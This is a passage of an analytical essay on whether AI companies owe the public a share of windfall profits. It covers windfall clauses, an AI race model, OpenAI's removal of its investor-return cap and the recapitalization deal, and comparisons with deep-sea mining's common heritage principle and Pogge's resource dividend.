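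O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving new investors a claim on windfall profits that ranks ahead of the distributor's. But if new shares are exempt from the clause, a company can dilute its promise by issuing more of them. Suppose a start-up with 100 shares signs a clause with a 20% rate, then issues 300 exempt shares. The clause now covers only a quarter of the profits, so the effective rate is 5%. If the company uses the new money to buy back the original 100 shares, it owes nothing. Protecting the public's share therefore requires investors to bear some of the cost.

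### A model in which everyone signs

If every competitor signed a windfall clause, investors and managers would not have to worry about rivals that hadn't. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explores what might happen then, using a model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

Each firm in the model has a capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everybody with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a firm hates losing. A firm with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a rival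 to win, while a firm with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms, *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − 0.2. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is 0.5*s*. Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever *s* is above 0.4, so the leader keeps its safety at 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

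A windfall clause adds two parameters to the model. The pledged share, *τ*, is the fraction of the prize that the winner donates. Donation enmity, *d*, measures how much firms dislike the causes that receive it. At 0, firms value the donations as much as their own profits, and at 1, they value them no more than a disaster. Since winner and loser get the same satisfaction from the donations, a larger pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. Enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), so the leader can take more safety precautions before the runner-up is tempted to overtake. But the pledge also lowers the value of the prize from 1 to 1 − *τd*.

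The table continues the example with *d* at 0.2, which means that firms like the causes fairly well.

| Pledged share | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16.2% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging almost two-thirds of the prize, because it is then certain to survive and collect the rest. If firms disliked the causes more, with *d* at 0.8, the leader would need to pledge 88% to ensure full safety. That would reduce its payoff to only 0.29, so it would refuse.

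The second row shows the share that a company with profits of 5% of gross world product would give under the 2020 formula. Giving that share hardly changes the odds. Rates low enough to persuade firms to sign may be too low to slow the race.

Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining. In their standard case, with two firms that do not yet know their capabilities, both prefer pledging the entire prize to having no clause if *d* is at most about 0.4. A more dangerous race makes signing more attractive, because firms expect less from competing without a clause. With five firms instead of two, their formula raises the limit on *d* to about 0.67. They also find that firms rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. The leader may wish it had pledged less, but it still prefers the original clause to none.

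The third finding is weaker than it sounds. As Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a leader with a big enough lead would choose full safety anyway, so the clause costs it money and gives it nothing. They do not spell out how common this is, but their equations imply a lead that big 56% of the time in their standard case and 24% of the time with five firms. Such a leader would want to escape the clause. Its escape would make nobody less safe, but the public would lose the money. A company without close rivals is also the most likely to earn a windfall, so the promise is least reliable in the situation for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed it.

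The results also depend on strong assumptions. One is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal anywhere in the world is enough to stop it. Getting everyone to sign could also be risky. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if companies loudly urged each other to join, British regulators might treat the clause as an agreement to restrict competition. That is unlikely, but if it happened, the clause would be void and companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

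The model also assumes that the winner pays, which Leike doubted. It assumes that safety always slows development and that a disaster would hurt all firms equally. Managers who thought the danger was slight would have little reason to sign. Bova and colleagues show that a clause could make every firm better off, but only evidence about real companies could show whether it would.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If rivals share the prize equally, fear of losing gives neither a reason to deploy dangerous AI early. The paper offers the windfall clause as a way to share the prize, but the clause pays a distributor, not the losing company, so it makes losing less bad for that company only if the company cares about the causes the distributor funds.

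Firms seem to have much less reason to sign when they don't face a shared danger. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that could share profits with workers, who would spend some of the money on the firms' products. No firm in the model shares voluntarily. If workers spent 60 cents of each dollar in the industry and five firms split the sales equally, a firm that gave away a dollar would get only 12 cents back.

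### What companies have done with other promises

Companies sometimes keep expensive promises. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it promised to give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. AI companies have a shorter record, and much of it is hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the safety promises that 16 companies made to the American government. Apart from a promise to report publicly, none gave the public a way to verify what the companies had done.

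A windfall clause would be easier to check, because auditors already examine profits and a formula would set the payment. But people can watch a company abandon a promise without being able to stop it. OpenAI, for example, publicly capped its investors' returns and later removed the cap.

A company that would not give out of generosity may still give because it fears governments. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. The governor turned it down without consulting the Congolese, because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

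## OpenAI's cap on investor returns and its removal

In 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published their proposal, OpenAI adopted a more demanding arrangement. It capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with everything above the cap going to a nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, before it had made any windfall profits.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders expected donations to pay for the research, but computing turned out to be far too expensive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response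 to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to the attorney general of California.

In March 2019, the nonprofit therefore set up a company that it controlled and that could sell stakes to investors and offer them to employees. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. An investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Employees' returns were also capped.

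OpenAI said it offered investors a return because it could not otherwise raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing and staff. It said it capped that return because it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors, and wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. It justified the multiple of 100 by the risk the first investors were taking. The limit was generous, since an investment has to grow by about 36% a year to multiply a hundredfold in 15 years.

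OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, and negotiated each cap separately. In 2021 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the cap was a single-digit multiple. But in 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not announced. After ten such increases, a cap of 5 times an investment would rise to 31 times. A cap that rises this fast eventually stops limiting returns unless the company's value grows even faster, so the cap may have been weakening well before OpenAI removed it.

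### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's lawyers told California that the cap was making it hard to raise money. Many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

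Altman gave employees a different explanation in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* objects that nobody would need to remove the caps if OpenAI no longer expected trillion-dollar profits. Investors who pushed for the removal presumably thought their returns might reach the caps.

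That objection is only partly right. An investor with a single-digit cap could hit it long before OpenAI earned a trillion dollars, and so could oppose the cap without expecting a windfall. Some investors may also have disliked the complexity, as the lawyers suggested. But any profit that investors hoped to gain from removing the caps would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's claim still had some value, even if competition had made it less valuable.

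### What the attorneys general negotiated

To settle the matter, OpenAI had to satisfy its investors and also the attorneys general of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit has its headquarters. In the United States, a state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and supervises charities on behalf of the people they are meant to serve.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to have the nonprofit's assets valued and transferred to organisations independent of OpenAI. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

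The final deal, a recapitalization in October 2025, replaced the existing claims on OpenAI's profits with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Investors, employees and the nonprofit received these shares, which have no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26%. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued this stake at about $130 billion, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

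The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The higher the price at that point, the more shares the Foundation gets.

The Foundation's power over the company comes from separate shares, called Class N. These let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them, and the company can't change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's consent. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. It could therefore give away all its wealth and keep these powers.

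In return for not objecting, the two attorneys general obtained a series of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of an AI system.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
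- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its technology and staff free of charge.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a move out of the state.

A court in San Francisco can settle disputes about the agreement, but most of the conditions concern who runs OpenAI and how safely, rather than how the public will share in its profits. None of the agreement's 28 paragraphs sets a minimum that the Foundation must give away each year or guarantees that the Foundation's stake in OpenAI will stay at 26%.

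### What the nonprofit gave up

Let *V* be the total value the company can distribute, and let *C* be the most that investors and employees could collect under their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *C* once investors and employees have received their maximum. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when 0.74*V* = *C*, so the nonprofit gets more under the cap only when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

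OpenAI has not published the total of the caps, so the table simply assumes that *C* is $1 trillion.

| Value to distribute | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
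| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit exchanged a claim that paid off mainly if OpenAI was extremely successful for one that also pays off if its success is ordinary. The nonprofit will probably be better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but it could lose most of what it would have received under the old claim if OpenAI earns a windfall.

The difference is clearest for the company in the earlier example, with annual profits of 5% of gross world product, or $6.4 trillion. The next table ignores tax and assumes that the company pays out all its profits. For the cap, it also assumes that investors and employees have already collected their maximum.

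| Arrangement | To the distributor or nonprofit each year | Per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause at the 2020 rates | $1,036 billion | $125 |
| 26% stake | $1,664 billion | $200 |
| OpenAI's original cap | $6,400 billion | $771 |

Even the reduced stake would bring in more than the windfall clause. The original cap would bring in nearly four times as much as the stake, because it set no upper limit on what the public could receive.

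These sums leave out the capped stake that the nonprofit also held, which it had received in 2019 for assets it transferred to the company. With that stake, it would have collected something even in the first two rows of the earlier table. The sums also leave out dilution, which makes the new stake less valuable than it looks. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to make up a fifth of the company, the Foundation's 26% would shrink to 20.8%, though the company would have more money to invest. Under the old structure, new investors would have added to *C* instead.

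The warrant would give the Foundation extra shares, but OpenAI describes them only as "significant". If there were $10 trillion to distribute, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90% to give it as much as it would have received under the cap.

The stake also has an advantage in timing. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have been among the last to be paid, whereas shares have a value now. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, his announcement as chair of OpenAI's board, said the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Suppose the cap would have paid out ten years later than the stake. At the 10% discount rate that O'Keefe and colleagues used, *V* would have to exceed about 3.1 times *C*, rather than 1.35 times, for the cap to be worth more. With a delay of 15 years, the stake would be worth more whatever the value of *V*.

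In a real windfall, though, the delay would be short, because a company making $6.4 trillion a year could pay off $1 trillion of capped claims in about two months. Delay is therefore a weak reason to prefer the stake in the case the cap was designed for, but it is a good one if OpenAI grows slowly.

OpenAI's best argument is that the company would have had less to distribute with the cap, because fewer people would have invested. Suppose it can distribute $5 trillion without the cap, and the nonprofit's stake brings in $1.3 trillion. With the cap, the nonprofit would have received the same amount if the company had only $2.3 trillion to distribute. In this example, removing the cap therefore benefits the nonprofit only if it more than doubles what the company can distribute. That is possible if rivals would otherwise have overtaken OpenAI, as its lawyers feared, but investors' reluctance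 alone does not prove that the effect would be so large.

### A rich charity with an overlapping board

The New York Times obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. At the end of that year, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. That made it the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Divided equally among everyone alive, its holdings would come to about $20 per person.

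The nonprofit started the year with about $14 million on hand, but it also held claims on the company's profits that could have been worth far more. It gave up those claims in the recapitalization, so the deal did not necessarily make it $167 billion richer.

The Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. That percentage is a poor measure of its generosity, since it received the shares only in late October and cannot spend them without selling or borrowing against them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion, with no deadline, for health research and protection against AI's risks. At the recent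 rate, approving $25 billion in grants would take about 17 years.

Critics worry more about who runs the Foundation than about how fast it gives money away. By October 2026, nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the deal's first year by opponents of the restructuring. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano's appointment met California's requirement several weeks early.

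Those directors owe the Foundation loyalty to its charitable mission, but as directors of the company they must also weigh shareholders' interests. If the company wanted to issue shares that would dilute the Foundation's stake, the same nine people would represent both the company and the Foundation. In 2019, OpenAI allowed only directors without a financial stake in the company to vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who sit on both boards, own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the deal with California.

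OpenAI responds that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, since a separate board that knew little about the business might control it only on paper. California accepted the overlap but required shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each body. Training cannot remove a conflict of interest, though it may remind directors that they have one. The Foundation has strong formal power over OpenAI, but to use it, the shared directors would have to overrule decisions they helped make.

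### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI business, challenged its turn to profit in 2024 by suing OpenAI and Altman for breach of charitable trust. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he argued that the defendants had used a charity to enrich themselves. He also asked California to make him a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused.

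The case reached a jury in Oakland in 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the limit was three years and that the jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

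OpenAI won the case because the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at that question, the first on the verdict form, and never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). Legal deadlines protect people from having to defend old decisions forever, but an obligation of justice still holds after the deadline passes.

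### Who could object for humanity

The people meant to benefit from OpenAI's mission had even less power than Musk to contest the deal. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The farmer in Malawi therefore had a legal representative in Attorney General Jennings, but only Delaware's voters could elect Jennings, and the farmer could not instruct or dismiss her.

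California's position was even more awkward. Bonta signed the agreement on behalf of the people of California, and it describes the charity's assets in the state as benefiting them. Under the agreement, OpenAI will keep its headquarters there and expand its presence, subject to the boards' legal duties. A Californian official can reasonably want jobs for the state, but those jobs are not much use to the farmer. If an official represents both local voters and everyone on Earth, only the voters can punish him for neglecting their interests.

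Even so, the attorneys general had influence that others lacked. They could negotiate with OpenAI because they had the power to go to court, whereas the petitioners had to persuade an attorney general to act. OpenAI reversed its plan to end the nonprofit's control after the attorneys general became involved, and Jennings hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

### Whether the public was owed the cap

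Nobody had a right to the cap before OpenAI offered it. If its founders had started an ordinary company in 2015, no promise would have required them to limit investors' returns, though another ground for sharing might still have applied.

By 2025, however, the offer had become a property right held by a charity. The charity was entitled to everything above the cap, and OpenAI's own lawyers counted that right among its charitable assets. Suppose Ana puts $200 in a trust for a food bank. She didn't have to give the money, but she can't take it back because she has found a better use for it. The trustee may exchange it for shares worth $200 without wronging the food bank's clients. If the shares are worth only $120, the trust has lost $80 meant for the food bank.

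OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might change the structure, but that did not entitle it to give away the charity's assets. The public was therefore owed a fair exchange rather than the cap itself. California consented on the basis that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit and that OpenAI's information was accurate. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement gives a value for the claim the nonprofit surrendered. Without that figure and the probabilities used to estimate it, outsiders cannot check whether a 26% stake and a warrant were enough.

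Any such figure would have been uncertain, because much of the claim's value lay in the small chance of an enormous profit. A price that is fair at the time of sale can also leave the seller much poorer later, as when someone sells a lottery ticket that later wins. If OpenAI earns a windfall, the public will have lost a great deal compared with the original plan, even if the attorneys general accepted a reasonable price in 2025. In that case they would have wronged nobody, but the deal would still have removed most of the protection against the outcome the cap was meant to prevent.

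The public's claim was also weaker than a personal entitlement. Charity law required OpenAI's nonprofit to use its assets for its mission, but it did not entitle the farmer to $771, $200, or any other sum. The directors could spend everything on medical research that never benefited her, provided they were honestly pursuing the mission.

This kind of claim exists only because OpenAI chose to begin as a charity. Google and Anthropic never gave a charity the right to all their profits above a limit, so no attorney general can ask them to pay a fair price for taking that right back. If every company that earns a windfall owes the public a share, the reason must be something other than the company's own promises.

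## Deep-sea mining and the common heritage of mankind

One possible reason for sharing windfall profits from AI is that AI companies profit from something that belongs to everyone. International law treats the minerals of the deep seabed this way, as a common heritage that belongs to humanity as a whole and that companies may exploit only for everyone's benefit.

### Pardo's warning

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a committee of the General Assembly that a few countries would soon be able to seize the ocean floor. The resources at stake included manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal that lie loose on the seabed, often several kilometres down. Pardo cited estimates, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), that the Pacific nodules alone held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption,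 compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. Mining, shipping and processing a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50, and the metal would sell for $40 to $100.

Pardo argued that the law of the time encouraged whoever had the technology to take the seabed, and he thought it an "intolerable injustice" that a handful of nations might keep most of the world's resources. He also worried that large supplies of metal from the ocean would hold down prices for countries that depended on mineral exports.

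An American congressman had already asked why there was any hurry, since nobody could yet mine at such depths. Pardo replied that governments should consider an international authority before events became irreversible. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI companies to commit early to sharing windfall profits for much the same reason. But mining has taken longer than Pardo expected. Nearly 60 years later, nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so there has been no revenue to share.

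### The rules of 1982

In 1970, the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. The United States voted in favour. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention put this principle into a treaty, which about 170 parties have joined.

The treaty calls this part of the seabed the Area. Its main rules are in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*:

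- No state, company or person may own any part of the Area, and the treaty's members must not recognise anyone's claim to do so.
- All rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and an International Seabed Authority acts on humanity's behalf.
- Mining must benefit everyone, wherever they live, with particular attention to developing countries.
- The Authority must arrange for "equitable sharing" of the financial benefits.

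A miner can still sell nickel from the Area at a profit, but only under the Authority's rules. These principles establish who has the claim, who owes the money and who collects it, but not how much a miner owes or what counts as equitable.

### A royalty from the outer continental shelf

The treaty also narrowed the common heritage by giving coastal states the resources of the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and further where their continental shelf extends beyond that. Much of the oil and gas that might have paid for a generous scheme therefore went to individual countries.

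In return, states with broad shelves had to give up a share of what they produce beyond 200 miles. Under Article 82 of the United Nations treaty, a coastal state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It pays 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth and stays there. The Authority passes the payments on to the treaty's members, giving particular weight to the needs of the poorest and landlocked countries. A developing country that is a net importer of a mineral doesn't have to pay for producing it.

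If a site produced $1 billion worth of oil every year for 20 years, the coastal state would owe $280 million over the first 12 years and $560 million over the remaining eight. The total, $840 million, would be 4.2% of the value of the oil. No country is known to have made such a payment yet.

Unlike a windfall clause, Article 82 applies to production, whether or not anyone makes a profit. That makes sense if the payment is for using up a shared resource. A 7% charge on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would come to about $4.8 billion a year, even though the company made an operating loss in that quarter. A windfall clause would currently bring in nothing. If Anthropic had a 15% profit margin, the charge would take almost half its profit.

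### How the scheme weakened

Besides imposing a duty to share, the 1982 treaty could have required mining companies to sell their technology to developing countries and to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. It also limited how much metal anyone could take from the seabed, to protect producers on land, and required its members to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of these rules and because the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council.

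A 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It removed the compulsory technology transfer, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The Enterprise would now have to start with joint ventures. The agreement also dropped a fixed fee of $1 million a year for each mining contract, gave the main industrial countries more power to block decisions and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. It left the principle of common heritage unchanged but committed rich countries to much less.

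President Bill Clinton signed the agreement and sent the treaty to the Senate, which has never approved it. Opponents object to giving an international body authority over American companies and to paying royalties under Article 82. UNCLOS Debate's *Revenue sharing agreements in UNCLOS are not a reason to reject the treaty* argues that the royalties are small compared with what companies pay to drill in other countries' waters, and that negotiators consulted the American oil and gas industry about them.

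The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but it missed its own target to adopt rules for commercial mining by July 2025. Some companies have turned to the United States instead. A 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license companies to explore and mine in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects NOAA to decide by mid-December on its applications for an exploration licence and a mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that a second company's application has passed an early step. By October, the areas that companies had claimed through the United States were comparable in size to those licensed by the Authority,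 according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, accuses the United States of letting companies bypass the United Nations' protections. The United States holds that a country outside the treaty may mine the high seas. Conservation groups have sued NOAA, but their complaint, as described in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), is about documents that NOAA failed to publish, not humanity's ownership of the minerals.

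The United States does act as an owner in its own waters. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The price is low, but the company still had to pay for access. On the international seabed, by contrast, a company with an American licence might pay humanity nothing.

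### Pogge's Global Resources Dividend

The treaty leaves oil wells and mines on land to the countries that control them. The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks justice requires sharing some of the value of these resources too. In his 2002 book *World Poverty and Human Rights*, he proposed a Global Resources Dividend, under which governments would keep control of the resources in their territory but pay a small part of the value of any they used or sold. Pogge compared the world's poor to shareholders who have no vote but are entitled to part of the income.

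Pogge starts from John Locke's view that people may take things from nature if they leave "enough and as good" for others. He argues that rich people use far more of the world's resources than the poor do and pay the poor nothing for excluding them. When a rich country buys oil from a dictator, for example, the money goes to the dictator and the country's poor may never see it. Pogge also argues that rich countries help to impose economic rules that keep people poor, and that today's inequality grew out of conquest, slavery and colonial rule.

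Pogge suggested raising up to 1% of the world's income, then a little over $300 billion a year. World income is now $128 trillion, so 1% would be $1.28 trillion, the same as the windfall threshold. He called the scheme a dividend, but the money would go towards ending severe poverty rather than to everyone equally. If the full $1.28 trillion went to the poorest tenth of the world, each person would get about $1,540 a year. Pogge proposed that other countries enforce payment by putting duties on imports from any country that refused to contribute.

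Pogge chose the amount by asking what it would take to end severe poverty. Ending poverty is a good reason to raise the money, but the amount needed does not measure what people have lost by being excluded from natural resources. If the resources were worth less, the poor would need just as much. And if everyone has an equal claim to the resources, rich people have one too. Pogge's other grounds better explain why the poor should come first.

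### The seabed was found, and AI was made

The main objection to treating AI like the seabed is that AI models exist only because people designed chips, wrote software and ran enormous computations. Nobody made the nodules, so nobody can claim to deserve them for having made them.

Suppose Ana picks up driftwood from a beach that the whole village owns and carves it into a chair. The wood is worth $10 and the chair sells for $200. The villagers can reasonably ask for $10. Their wood was necessary for the chair, but so was Ana, and any of them could have picked up the wood.

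The same reasoning limits humanity's claim even on the seabed. On the figures Pardo cited, a ton of nodules would leave $11.50 to $71.50 after costs. Part of that would have to reward investors for their risk, and humanity could claim only the rest, which is the value of the nodules it owns.

Defenders of a wider principle can cite Article 149, which already covers some things that people made. It requires the treaty's members to preserve or dispose of historical objects found in the Area, such as old wrecks, for the benefit of humanity as a whole. But the makers of these objects are long dead, and the countries the objects came from still have preferential rights. *Cyberspace as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Al Asyari, 2023) goes further and applies the principle to the internet, which living people built and still maintain. Calling something like this a common heritage doesn't explain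 why its builders have lost their claim to it.

The objection is weaker against the claim that AI is built from inherited knowledge and other people's writing, but that claim is about human work rather than natural resources. Anyone who argues from natural resources alone has to consider which ones AI uses up.

### What the natural inputs would justify

AI uses at least three resources that nobody made. The power stations that supply it may emit carbon dioxide into the atmosphere, its hardware contains minerals, and many people use it over the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones and satellites share.

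The table takes the company from the earlier examples, with profits of $6.4 trillion a year, and makes deliberately generous assumptions about what it would owe:

- **Atmosphere:** it uses a terawatt of electricity around the clock, roughly a quarter of what the world now generates. All of it comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and the company pays $100 a tonne.
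- **Spectrum:** it pays $81 billion every year, about what the largest American spectrum auction raised in 2021 for licences lasting 15 years.
- **Minerals:** it buys $1 trillion worth of hardware a year. Raw minerals make up 5% of the cost, and it pays 7% of their value, the top rate under Article 82.

| Input | Owed per year | Share of profits | Per living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | $350 billion | 5.5% | $42 |
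| Spectrum | $81 billion | 1.3% | $10 |
| Minerals | $3.5 billion | 0.05% | $0.42 |
| Total | $435 billion | 6.8% | $52 |

Even this total is well under half of the $1,036 billion that the company would owe under the windfall clause. The real total would probably be much lower. A company that ran on nuclear power would owe almost nothing for the atmosphere, phone companies have already paid governments for their frequencies, and mining companies often pay royalties. If humanity owns these resources, part of its complaint is against the governments that kept the money.

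A steelworks would owe as much as an AI company with the same emissions, even if the steelworks barely made a profit. So a company's use of natural resources is no special reason for it to share a windfall.

Humanity could demand more if it could refuse access altogether, just as the only owner of a well in the desert can charge a thirsty traveller everything he has. Most people would call that extortion, because the price depends on how badly he needs the water and how much he can pay. A claim of justice should depend on what the company takes from others, which does not grow just because the company becomes richer.

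### Calling AI a common heritage

*Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Khong and Su Wai Mon, 2023) proposes applying the common heritage label to the components of AI, such as datasets and algorithms, and freeing them from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment with them. This would share the technology instead of the profits. If it worked, rivals could copy a leading company more easily, and there might be no windfall to divide.

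Tzimas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, suggests global commons rules for AI systems that are more than things but not yet fully autonomous beings, and for whatever those systems create. His proposal comes closer to covering an AI company's output, but it is about regulating such systems and does not set any payment.

Public figures tend to use looser language. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told a summit in New Delhi that AI's future cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (United Nations, 2026), which is an argument about who should make decisions. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* describes a declaration by scientists who want AI to benefit all of humanity. In economics, a public good is something, such as a lighthouse, that many people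 can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using. It can be privately owned. Noema's *Pope Leo* connects an encyclical on AI with the universal destination of goods, the Catholic teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everyone. This comes closest to a claim on the wealth itself, though the teaching allows private property and does not specify how much should be shared.

A sceptic can reply that calling something a common heritage creates no duty to pay unless an institution exists to set and collect the payments. For example, a 1979 treaty declared the Moon a common heritage but left its members to set up rules once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states belong to the treaty, and the United States, Russia and China do not. No company owes anyone a share of lunar minerals under it, because no body exists to set or collect that share.

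The sceptic is right about the law, but whether the reply also works against a claim of justice depends on how definite the claim is. Ana would owe her neighbour $200 even if every court closed, because both of them know the sum. Eight billion people's claim on the atmosphere is vague, and until somebody sets a rate and a recipient, even a conscientious company cannot know how much to pay or to whom. But the company could still support creating an institution to decide, and it would struggle to justify lobbying against one. Pardo asked much the same of governments in 1967.

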